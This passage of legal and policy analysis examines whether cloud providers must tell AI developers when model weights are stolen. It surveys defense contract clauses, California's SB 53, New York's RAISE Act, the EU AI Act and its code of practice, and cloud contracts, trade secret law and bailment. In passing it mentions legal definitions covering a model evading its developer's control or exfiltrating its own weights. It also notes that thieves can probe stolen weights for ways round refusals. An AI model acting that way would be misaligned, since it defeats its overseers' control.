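The developer's purpose in making the model matters more. Suppose a contractor trains a model on restricted sonar recordings to help a navy identify submarines. The weights have a military application, the contractor developed them for the contract, and the Defense Department would almost certainly restrict their distribution. They would therefore be covered defense information even if they contained no personal information. The training recordings and the code would probably be covered too.

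The clause does not cover the weights of a general-purpose chatbot model if the developer built it for the public and later sold the department access, because the developer did not create the weights in support of a defense contract. The department also leaves the clause out of contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. If the developer later trained a version on restricted engineering documents, the clause could cover that version but not the original. However, a thief who stole the original would have most of what made the new version valuable. The clause also does not cover weights that anyone can lawfully download without restriction.

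For covered weights, the trigger is broader than in any of the state laws. A cyber incident includes actions over a computer network that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or the information in it. A compromise includes a violation of security policy in which disclosure or copying "may have occurred". The provider in the worked example could not cite its missing traffic records as a reason not to report, because nine days of stolen administrator credentials plainly had a potentially adverse effect. The clause also has no encryption exception.

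The contractor must report such an incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. If the contractor stores covered information with an outside cloud provider, it must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the federal FedRAMP Moderate standard. It must also require the provider to comply with the clause's paragraphs on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and helping with investigations.

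The developer might not hear about the theft from the provider. The reporting paragraph directs reports to the Defense Department and does not mention a cloud provider's customer. A provider that discovered the intrusion on day 9 and reported it to the department by day 12 could argue that it had complied. The developer might learn of the theft only when an official asked it for help assessing the damage. Subcontractors that report an incident must give the main contractor the report's reference number, but contractors do not usually treat a company selling ordinary cloud storage as a subcontractor.

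In December 2023 the department issued a memo about cloud providers that claim to meet the FedRAMP standard but lack formal authorization. The memo told contractors to ensure that such a provider could notify them of incidents, and said the department would hold the contractor responsible for reporting a compromise. Having the contractor report is more sensible, because it knows which contracts and files are involved. But the developer still has to secure notice from the provider in their agreement. The clause gives it a strong reason to do so but doesn't supply the wording.

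The duty to preserve evidence could help a developer even if the notice arrived late. A company that reports an incident must keep images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days, in case the department requests them. In the worked example, those images might show whether the intruder had opened the weights. The developer would need a contractual right to examine them, since the provider preserves them for the government.

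### Provider duties without personal data

The banking and defense rules show that a legislature or regulator can protect weights without classifying them as personal data. Banks get notice because other people depend on their services, and the Defense Department gets reports because an enemy could use the information. Lawmakers could have similar reasons to require notice when a powerful model is stolen. Other reporting laws would not give the developer that notice, because the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) provides for reports to the government and public companies' filings are for investors.

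Lawmakers could build a workable notification duty from parts of the existing rules. They could apply it directly to providers, as the banking agencies did, and set a limit of 72 hours after the provider becomes aware of an intrusion, as in Regulation S-P. They could also follow the defense clause and require notice when weights may have been copied. The developer would have to tell the provider in advance which storage held its weights, because the provider can't recognize them from the outside. Some of the provider's staff would then know where the most valuable files were, so the provider would need to guard this information.

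The strongest objection to such a duty is that a provider whose administrator credentials were stolen might have to send thousands of warnings, most of them about files nobody touched. This concern is reasonable for notices to the public, who can tire of them, but much weaker for notices to a few AI developers with their own security teams. The FTC's staff estimated the labor cost of a short breach report to the agency at $330. A notice to a developer might cost more after legal review, but that would be trivial compared with the cost of training a large model.

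## AI laws that name model weights, and who must report under them

California, New York and the European Union have rules that name model weights and require companies to report certain incidents involving them. The rules are meant to protect the public from misuse of powerful models, so they apply whether or not the weights contain anyone's personal details. All of them require the developer to report to a government body, but none requires a cloud provider to tell the developer anything.

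### California's injury requirement

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorization counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

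An incident can therefore count even if the intruder doesn't copy the weights, but only if someone is injured. Copying the weights doesn't itself injure anyone, so any injury would come later, when the thief used the model, perhaps to attack a hospital's computers. Someone would then have to connect the attack to the stolen model, which runs on the thief's machines and leaves no record with the developer.

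Legislators added the injury condition late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary. The condition spares the state a report every time an employee opens a file without permission, but it also means that the state learns of a theft only after harm that the state might have helped to prevent.

A developer normally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, a developer that learned a terrorist group had stolen its weights would not, if the law is read literally, have to report the theft under either deadline until the group had injured someone.

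SB 53 also requires reports of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in damage to tangible or intangible property. The harm must result from something the model itself did, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Copying a model's weights is none of these, even if they are worth more than $1 billion, and a fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

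A cloud provider has no reporting duty under SB 53 unless it is also a frontier developer, as Google is. Even then, it must report only incidents that concern its own frontier models, not a customer's. The Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from members of the public, so a provider could submit one voluntarily. The statute lets the office pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list the developer whose model is at risk as a recipient.

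SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which covers incidents involving weights that result in damage to or loss of property, so a theft might qualify. However, that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and the ban on retaliation binds only frontier developers. SB 53 would therefore not protect an engineer at an ordinary cloud company who warned a customer against the employer's wishes.

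### New York's two versions

New York's legislature initially passed a broader rule in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required large developers to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. Safety incidents included the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorized access to them, even if no one had been hurt.

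The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime committed by a model acting largely on its own. Whether a theft increased that risk would have depended on what the model could do, and the developer would usually have had the best evidence of that. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the sponsor's announcement, gives the example of a malicious actor stealing "a dangerous AI model". A developer could have argued that its stolen model was not dangerous enough to report. Still, this version would have required some reports in time for the state to act.

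Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it substantially. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so its broader rule seems to have been technically in force for about a week in March.

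The amended act keeps the 72-hour limit. Under Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), this period would have started only when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. In the final text, the period can also start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by delaying that determination.

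The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Reports now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers about thefts that have not yet injured anyone. Extending the requirements to cloud providers would be harder, because the act regulates developers.

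### The European Union's five-day rule

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's "provider" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops the model, so in the worked example the AI developer has these duties, not the cloud company.

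These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU AI Act doesn't clearly require developers to report stolen weights. It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lawyer could argue that stealing a valuable model seriously harms property, although the developer still has the original. Recital 115 mentions model theft, but as something developers should guard against rather than report. Gold observes that incident reporting under the Act's rules for high-risk systems is aimed at safety harms rather than security breaches.

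The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself. Access alone therefore counts as exfiltration, and the associated assets might include checkpoints or training code. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody has been hurt.

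This is the broadest of the rules now in force, but it has two weak points. First, the code's rules of interpretation give the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, so a developer that wanted to keep a theft quiet could argue that it was not a "serious incident" under the Act and that the five-day limit never applied. Second, the deadline covers breaches to which the model's involvement "led", which describes hacking by a model better than the theft of its weights. Neither argument is very convincing, because the glossary mentions unauthorized actors, and it would have little reason to do so if the code did not cover outside thieves.

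The code is also voluntary. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider it an adequate way to show compliance. Under Article 55, a developer that doesn't follow the code has to demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. It could propose a reporting procedure that left out thefts of weights, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that procedure.

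| | When an incident involving weights counts | Developer reports to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | It results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | It shows an increased risk of critical harm | Attorney general and homeland security division | 72 hours from learning of it or having reason to believe it |
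| RAISE Act as amended, from 1 January 2027 | It results in death or bodily injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining it or having reason to believe it |
| AI Act, Article 55, in force | It leads to one of the listed harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Unauthorized access or transfer | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days from becoming aware |

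### If the cloud provider stays silent

The developer in the worked example may not be large enough for the American laws. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵

operations. This is above the European threshold but less than half the American one. California and New York also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could more than double the total. Suppose that they do, and that the developer offers the model in Europe and has signed the EU code.

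If the cloud provider notices the intruder on day 9 but does not tell the developer, no government receives a report, and the developer has broken none of these rules. SB 53's 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's five days run from when the developer becomes aware of one. New York's 72 hours would not have begun, because the developer has learned no facts that could support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

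Unlike HIPAA, these AI laws don't start a deadline when a company merely should have known of an incident. A developer therefore doesn't miss a reporting deadline by failing to ask its provider about intrusions, although its security may be inadequate.

Suppose that criminals use the stolen model six months later to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer might read about the attack and have no reason to connect it with its own model. If police later found the weights on a seized server and told the developer, California's 15-day reporting period would begin then, more than six months after the provider learned of the intrusion. Under SB 53, California could not penalize the provider for its silence.

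If the provider had instead warned the developer on day 12, the developer would still have had nothing to report in California or New York at that point. Under the EU code, it would have had until day 17 to send a first report giving, to the best of its knowledge, the dates, the chain of events and its response. Most of that information would have been in the provider's logs. The developer would then have had to update the report at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, so it would have needed the provider's continuing help.

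### Pressure to demand notice by contract

Defenders of these laws could reply that cloud providers don't need a separate duty to report. A developer that must secure its weights will insist that its cloud provider report intrusions to it, and can write this into their contract. The Defense Department and the SEC rely on similar pressure.

European law gives the argument some support. Article 55 requires adequate security for a model's physical infrastructure, which a developer using rented machines can't provide without the owner's cooperation. The EU code also calls on developers to keep a registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's parameters, to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and to offer secure channels through which third parties can report security problems. A cloud provider is an obvious third party to offer such a channel to, but it doesn't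 have to use the channel unless its contract requires it.

The pressure is weaker in California. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework describing how it approaches several subjects, including security for unreleased weights. The developer could satisfy this by describing its encryption and access controls, without mentioning its cloud provider. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, so it has a reason not to promise anything that depends on another company's conduct. The amended RAISE Act requires a similar but more detailed framework.

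The pressure also falls on large developers, which need it least because they spend enough on computing to negotiate their own terms and would probably want prompt notice without any law. A startup that accepts a provider's standard contract has less bargaining power, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a security framework.

A cloud provider's contractual promise to report intrusions is also hard to enforce, because the developer can complain about a missing notice only if it learns of the intrusion some other way. A regulator with authority over cloud providers could inspect their incident records and penalize them for failing to send notices. The banking agencies' rule for service providers is a precedent.

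### Bills in Congress

No single federal framework governs AI security incidents, as Gold points out, and the main proposals of 2026 concern other problems.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls the 269-page draft the Great American AI Act and describes audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. An auditor could ask whether a laboratory's cloud contracts require notice of intrusions. But an audit every six months is no substitute for a warning within days, and auditing a laboratory would not by itself require its cloud provider to notify it of an intrusion.

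A House bill introduced on 25 June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports would not reveal a theft of weights, because a developer can find dangerous capabilities by testing its own model, but those tests can't detect an intrusion into its cloud provider's systems.

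Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company could switch off its own service, but not a copy on a thief's machines. If neither the company nor the department knew about the copy, they might believe they had ended the danger. Such a shutdown power would work much better alongside a duty to report stolen weights.

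*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. A court applying a duty of care might ask whether a careful developer would have arranged to be told about intrusions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Both proposals would give developers more reason to demand notice of intrusions, but as with SB 53, developers would have to obtain that notice themselves.

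Of these bills, the one closest to addressing theft is an October proposal for federal guidance on distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. One sponsor called it "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Distillation can give a competitor much of a model's ability without the weights. But the attacker has to send questions to the developer's service, so the developer has records of the attack and mainly needs help interpreting them. When an intruder copies weights through a cloud provider's control plane, however, the records are with the provider.

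If Congress overrides state AI laws without replacing their reporting rules, developers could be free of even the narrow reporting duties they have now. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

### Writing a duty for cloud providers

New York's original wording comes closest of these texts to a general American rule for reporting stolen weights before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers could return to it, but they would also need to require the company that detects the intrusion to report it.

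The most important question is how much the provider must know before it has to give notice. If the law required confirmed copying, the provider in the worked example would never have to warn the developer, because it has no record of outgoing traffic. Requiring notice of access to the weights, as the EU code does for developers, would be better, but the provider would still have no duty if its logs didn't show whether anyone had opened the files.

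A stricter rule would require notice whenever an unauthorized person could have accessed the weights, unless reliable logs showed that the person hadn't done so. The FTC applies a similar presumption to finance companies. With a 72-hour limit, the developer would receive notice by day 12.

The provider also has to know which customers to warn. A developer could register the storage that holds its weights, using the inventory that the EU code already asks for. The registration would have to cover backups and stay current when the provider moves data between disks. An intruder with administrator credentials could find the register and use it to locate the weights. To reduce that risk, the provider could keep the register on a separate system that only its incident response team can open, and list account numbers without stating what the accounts contain.

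New York has unintentionally created a simpler alternative. Under the amended RAISE Act, the state will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. A cloud provider could compare its customers with that list and warn any listed customer whose storage an intruder could have reached, without anyone having to mark individual files. Some notices would concern storage with nothing valuable in it, and smaller developers would need a way to add themselves to the list.

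Police may want the provider to keep quiet while they investigate. A law on weights could allow a delay for this, as California's breach statute does. But telling two or three people on a developer's security team is much less likely to alert an intruder than writing to thousands of consumers. Police would have a good reason to delay even this limited notice if they suspected that someone at the developer was involved. Lawmakers could require the agency to request the delay in writing and have the request expire after, say, ten days unless renewed.

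Prompt notice can help a developer limit the harm from a theft, although it cannot bring the weights back. The developer can replace its keys, move its next model elsewhere and look for signs that someone is using the stolen one. It can also prepare for attacks on its public service, since a thief can use the weights to search privately for ways around the model's refusals and then try them on the public version.

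Confidentiality is easier to arrange. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the AI Act protects trade secrets in information that developers submit. A notice from a cloud provider could have the same protection if a copy went to the government. The developer should also have to keep the details private, except in its own reports to regulators.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer could use the notice against the provider in court. The amended RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. After a theft from rented storage, that party would often be the cloud provider, and a notice admitting the intrusion would give the developer evidence against it. The law could state that sending a notice is not an admission of fault, while leaving the provider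 liable for poor security that the developer can prove by other means. Full immunity would go too far because it would remove a reason for providers to prevent intrusions.

### Too many alerts, exposed weaknesses and cost

A rule based on possible access could produce many false alarms, but registration would greatly reduce them. If a provider has 50,000 business customers and 20 of them have registered weights, even stolen credentials that could open every account would lead to only 20 notices. The law could also let a provider close a case without sending a notice if it established within the 72 hours that the intruder had not used the access. Some false alarms would remain, but a security team can check one in an afternoon.

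More seriously, a notice could reveal a weakness the provider has not yet fixed. The intruder already knows about it, but other attackers may not, and the same weakness may affect thousands of other customers. The notice also has to reach the developer safely. If the intruder is reading the developer's e-mail, a notice sent that way would reveal that the provider has detected the intrusion.

The provider can deal with most of this by limiting its first notice to what the developer needs to know, which is what storage the intruder could reach, on which dates, and whether the encryption keys were exposed. It can explain how the intruder got in after it has repaired the flaw. Each developer could name several people for the provider to telephone. New York will require large frontier developers to give the state a main contact and two alternates, so keeping a similar list for cloud providers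 would add little work.

The main cost would be keeping detailed access logs for registered storage and paying staff who can interpret them quickly. Providers would probably pass this cost on to the developers that register, which seems fair, since they would benefit most. But even a modest surcharge could deter a startup from registering, and its provider would then have no duty to warn it. Including basic registration in the price of storage would avoid this, but customers with no weights to protect would also have to pay for it.

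## What cloud contracts promise, and other ways a developer might learn

For most AI developers, no law clearly requires a cloud provider to report an intruder who reached only the weights, so any duty to do so would have to come from the developer's contract with the provider. Large providers promise to tell customers about certain breaches, mostly in addenda that follow the GDPR's rules for processors. Whether the promise covers weights depends mainly on how the contract defines "customer data". Some providers use the term for everything a customer stores, while others use it only for personal data.

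### Four sets of public terms

In its *Customer Agreement*, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) promises to help customers secure their content against unlawful access, and to tell them if a government demands that content. The agreement's security clause does not require AWS to tell customers about an intruder, but a separate data processing addendum does. The *Service Terms* (AWS, 2026) make that addendum part of the contract only when a customer uses AWS to process "Customer Data", as the addendum defines it.

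AWS's privacy page defines "customer data" as "the personal data you upload to your AWS account". The addendum for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud within the EU, defines the term similarly. It says AWS (2025) must report a breach of its security that leads to the "unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, Customer Data", or to its loss, destruction or alteration. In the same terms, AWS also promises to help secure all of the customer's content. Its duty to protect weights is therefore broader than its duty to report that an intruder has read them.

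Microsoft (2025) describes a reportable breach in nearly the same words but defines the data much more broadly. Its term Customer Data covers "all data" that a customer provides through an online service, and its listed examples include software as well as text and images. A theft of weights from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would therefore count, even though the promise is in a document called the Data Protection Addendum. This wording dates from April 2025. *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To in the Microsoft 365 Education* (Sharp, 2026) lists a September 2025 edition as current, so some details may have changed.

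Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* also covers more than personal data. A "Data Incident" is a breach of Google's security that leads to unauthorized access to Customer Data, among other harms, on systems Google controls. The addendum has a separate term, "Customer Personal Data", for the personal data within Customer Data, so Customer Data must also include files without personal data. Google has no obligation to examine customers' files to identify which laws apply, and it can send a notice without doing so.

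Google does not make the same promise for every service. Google's *Data Processing Addendum for SecOps Consulting Services and Managed Services* limits Data Incidents to those involving personal data. If a developer hired Google's security consultants and gave them access to its weights, Google's promise would be narrower for the consulting service than for the storage service.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, has public terms closer to Amazon's. Its *Terms of Service* refer customers to an addendum for "certain types of data". Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) covers only personal data that a customer uploads, and only when an incident "rises to the level of a security breach" under data protection law. Under these terms, a developer gets little more than the law already provides.

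The word "uploaded" is also a problem, because a developer that trains its model in the cloud never uploads the weights. Its training software writes them on the rented machines. Microsoft's definition covers data that the customer "provides", which is only slightly clearer. A court would probably decide that a developer provides a file when its software saves it to Azure storage, since the definition would otherwise leave out much of what customers keep there.

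### What OpenAI and Meta negotiated

Large developers can negotiate their own terms instead of accepting the public ones. CoreWeave has filed two of its negotiated contracts with the SEC, blacking out the most sensitive parts.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, puts the notice duty in the main contract and applies it to confidential information of any kind. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI if an unauthorized party has accessed that information, whatever the cause, or has entered a subcontractor's facilities associated with it, even if nobody can show that the intruder read anything. CoreWeave must also preserve the evidence and cooperate fully with OpenAI's investigation.

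The contract also uses the term "Processed Customer Data". In CoreWeave's public addendum the term means personal data, but here it means files and other materials "uploaded, created, modified, or stored" in OpenAI's environment, which plainly includes weights and checkpoints. However, the definition of a security incident refers instead to confidential information, which the contract describes as information that one party discloses to the other or obtains by observation. CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI did not disclose its weights merely by storing them on machines CoreWeave had no right to inspect. The argument is weak, since OpenAI is unlikely to have negotiated a notice clause that left out its most valuable files.

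CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta removes this doubt by listing Processed Customer Data as confidential information. CoreWeave must notify Meta "immediately" after discovering an incident, and no later than a deadline that is redacted in the public copy.

| Contract | Data covered by the promise | Are weights covered if they are not personal data? | When the provider must give notice |
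|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, European Sovereign Cloud | Personal data uploaded to the account | No | Without undue delay |
| Microsoft | All data the customer provides, as well as personal data | Yes | Promptly and without undue delay |
| Google Cloud | All customer data | Yes | Promptly and without undue delay |
| CoreWeave, public terms | Personal data uploaded to the service | No | Without undue delay |
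| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Confidential information | Almost certainly | Without undue delay; further wording hidden |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Confidential information, including all stored files | Yes | Immediately; outer limit hidden |

None of the four sets of public terms gives a deadline in hours, and under all of them the duty to notify begins when the provider becomes aware of the breach.

Outsiders cannot tell how typical the two negotiated contracts are. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports a multibillion-dollar deal, but the companies declined to disclose its precise financial terms. AWS may well have given its largest AI customers a promise that covers weights, while a startup that clicks "I Accept" gets only the public terms.

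### Intrusions that stop short of customer data

Under the public terms of all four companies, a provider could say it had nothing to report if someone stole the encryption keys it manages for customers but was not yet known to have touched their files. The provider generated those keys, so they are probably not data that a customer provided or uploaded. The theft would still mean that encryption no longer protected the developer's weights.

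The labels that customers attach to their storage may also fall outside the promise. Under its *Service Terms*, AWS does not treat tags, permissions and resource names as the customer's content, and it advises customers to keep confidential information out of them. An intruder who read a tag such as "final-weights" would learn where to find the weights. Microsoft's promise is wider because it also covers personal data that Microsoft generates while running its services, including coded identifiers in usage logs. If an intruder read records of what a developer's engineers had done, Microsoft would have to report the breach.

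Under its European terms, AWS does not have to report an "unsuccessful" incident, meaning one where no intruder reached either the customer's personal data or the AWS "equipment or facilities" that hold it. NVIDIA's addendum for its cloud services has the same exception. A developer could argue that any intruder who got into the storage equipment was therefore successful, and that AWS must report the intrusion even without proof that anyone opened a file. AWS could reply that the exception cannot broaden the main definition, which requires access to the data itself. AWS probably has the better argument, but a court could find the wording ambiguous and interpret it against AWS because AWS wrote it.

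The provider's staff largely decide when the duty to notify begins, as they do under California's statute. Microsoft says that, for its consulting and support business, the notification process for personal data begins when it declares that a breach has occurred. A customer can't easily challenge the date of that declaration, because the evidence is in the provider's records.

A notice may also fail to reach the developer. Microsoft and AWS can each choose how to send it, and both make the customer responsible for keeping its contact details current. If the registered contact is an engineer who left two years ago, the developer might never see the notice, even though the provider would have kept its promise.

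### Google's and Amazon's clauses in the worked example

Suppose first that the worked example had better logs, which recorded that the intruder opened the weights on day 4 and touched nothing else. If the provider had promised what Google promises, it would have to notify the developer promptly after finding that entry and describe "the Customer resources impacted", so the developer would learn which storage the intruder had opened. If the provider found the entry on day 12, the developer could reasonably expect to hear within a day or two.

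If the provider had instead made the promise in AWS's European addendum, it would owe the developer nothing under the contract, because nobody accessed personal data. The exception would be if the weights themselves count as personal data, which the developer has probably denied.

If the intruder also opened the chat logs, the outcomes are closer because both providers would have to give notice. Under Google's wording, the notice would also cover the weights, while under Amazon's, the provider could limit it to the logs and the developer would have to ask about everything else.

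In this case, the provider knows only that the credentials gave access to the storage. Both clauses require a breach of security "leading to" unauthorized access to the data, so even Google's wording might not require the provider to notify the developer. A broad definition of customer data helps little when nobody can tell whether the intruder opened any of it. The facilities clause in OpenAI's contract comes closer to solving this problem, but it covers only subcontractors' premises, and someone using stolen credentials may never enter a building.

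A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for notice whenever an unauthorized person obtains credentials or keys that could open its storage. That wording would apply on day 9 of the worked example, and a 72-hour deadline would give the provider time to rule out false alarms.

### What a broken promise is worth

A promise to give notice is worth less if the provider pays almost nothing for breaking it. AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and for lost profits. It caps other damages at what the customer paid, over the previous 12 months, for the services that gave rise to the claim. Storing the 1-terabyte model at, say, 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month costs $276 a year. If a court treated storage as the only relevant service, the cap would be $276 for a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

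For customers with accounts in the EU, these limits do not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A provider that knowingly hid a breach it had promised to report might therefore face a much larger claim from them.

The negotiated contracts allow more substantial claims, though the public copies omit the amounts. OpenAI's contract does not cap liability for a breach of confidentiality, but does cap it for a breach of CoreWeave's security standards. After a theft of weights, OpenAI would therefore argue that CoreWeave's failure was a breach of confidentiality rather than of the security standards, and CoreWeave would argue the opposite. Meta's contract settles this in CoreWeave's favor, because a breach of its security section does not count as a breach of confidentiality.

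Like the public terms of Microsoft, Google and AWS, OpenAI's contract provides that a notice is not in itself an admission of fault. This gives a provider one less reason to keep quiet, and the customer loses little by agreeing to it.

### Trade secret law

If the contract does not help, the developer might turn to trade secret law, which protects weights whether or not they contain personal data. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers technical information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar definition. An unreleased model on guarded servers should meet both definitions.

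Gold is more cautious. He writes that weights "may qualify", but that a developer could need novel technical methods to prove that a thief's model derives from its own. This problem is serious when someone has imitated a model by querying it, but much less so when an intruder has copied the file, because billions of identical numbers could not be a coincidence. Further training would change the numbers, but the copy would probably still resemble the original closely enough for an expert to recognize it.

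Neither law clearly requires a custodian to report a theft. Both target people who improperly acquire, use or disclose a secret, and a provider deceived by an intruder has not normally done so. The developer could sue the thief, if it could find them, but would have no trade secret claim against a provider merely for staying silent.

A developer that learns of a theft late may still be able to bring a trade secret claim. Under the American act, the owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The EU directive allows limitation periods of up to six years and lets each member state decide when they begin. A provider's notice could therefore start the limitation period, which would usually begin later if the provider said nothing.

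For contract claims, however, New York law, which governs both CoreWeave contracts, normally gives a customer six years from the breach of contract to sue, even if the customer didn't know about it. If a developer learned only after seven years that its provider had failed to warn it, it would probably be too late to sue, unless the provider had actively concealed the intrusion.

Delay does more damage to the evidence and to the secret. Companies delete old logs and reuse disks. A thief may sell the weights to a buyer who does not know they are stolen, and trade secret law generally does not make that buyer liable until they know or should know where the weights came from. If the thief publishes the weights, they may stop being a secret. A developer that learns of the theft within days can ask a court to order a known recipient to stop using the model, but a year later it may have to settle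 for damages.

### Negligence and bailment

The developer could also argue that the provider was negligent in failing to warn it. But American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, particularly between companies that could have dealt with the risk in their contract.

One exception is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to take reasonable care of personal data it had required its employees to provide, and that the employees could sue even though their losses were financial. But those employees had no real chance to negotiate, and the case concerned poor security rather than late notice.

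*Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016) is closer to the developer's position. Hackers broke into a marketing company's systems, where a business customer kept a valuable list of e-mail addresses. A federal appeals court treated the list's lost value as an indirect loss, which the contract excluded. The customer's negligence claim also failed. A court could easily treat the lost value of a stolen model the same way.

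The most useful precedent may be a case about burglar alarms, *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012). Burglars robbed a New York bank, which alleged that its security companies had known for weeks or longer that the alarm equipment was malfunctioning and had not told the bank. The state's highest court held that this could amount to gross negligence, which would make contractual limits on liability unenforceable. But it rejected the bank's tort claim because the companies' duties came from the contract. On this reasoning, a cloud provider that knew of an intruder and said nothing could lose the protection of its liability cap, but only if it had also breached its contract.

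Bailment law governs people who look after other people's property, such as warehouse keepers and garages. It includes a duty very close to the one a developer wants. In the English case *Coldman v. Hill* (1919), thieves took cattle from a farmer who was grazing them for their owner. The theft was not the farmer's fault, but he told neither the owner nor the police. The Court of Appeal held him liable unless he could prove that a prompt warning would not have helped to recover the animals.

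If a court applied the same rule to cloud storage, the provider in the worked example would have to warn the developer or show that a warning would have been useless. But bailment depends on possession, and courts have mostly refused to extend it to data. In *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database in the way a lien requires (a lien is a right to keep property until its owner pays). In 2012, a federal court in California dismissed a bailment claim after hackers stole the personal information of Sony's online gaming customers, because the customers had not handed over property that they expected Sony to return.

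Justice Neil Gorsuch took a more generous view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In a dissent about police searches, he suggested that people who entrust their data to a company might keep the rights of someone who has left goods with a bailee. A bailment claim over rented storage is still unlikely to succeed. A developer that put its own disks in a provider's building would have a stronger argument, because the disks are ordinary property.

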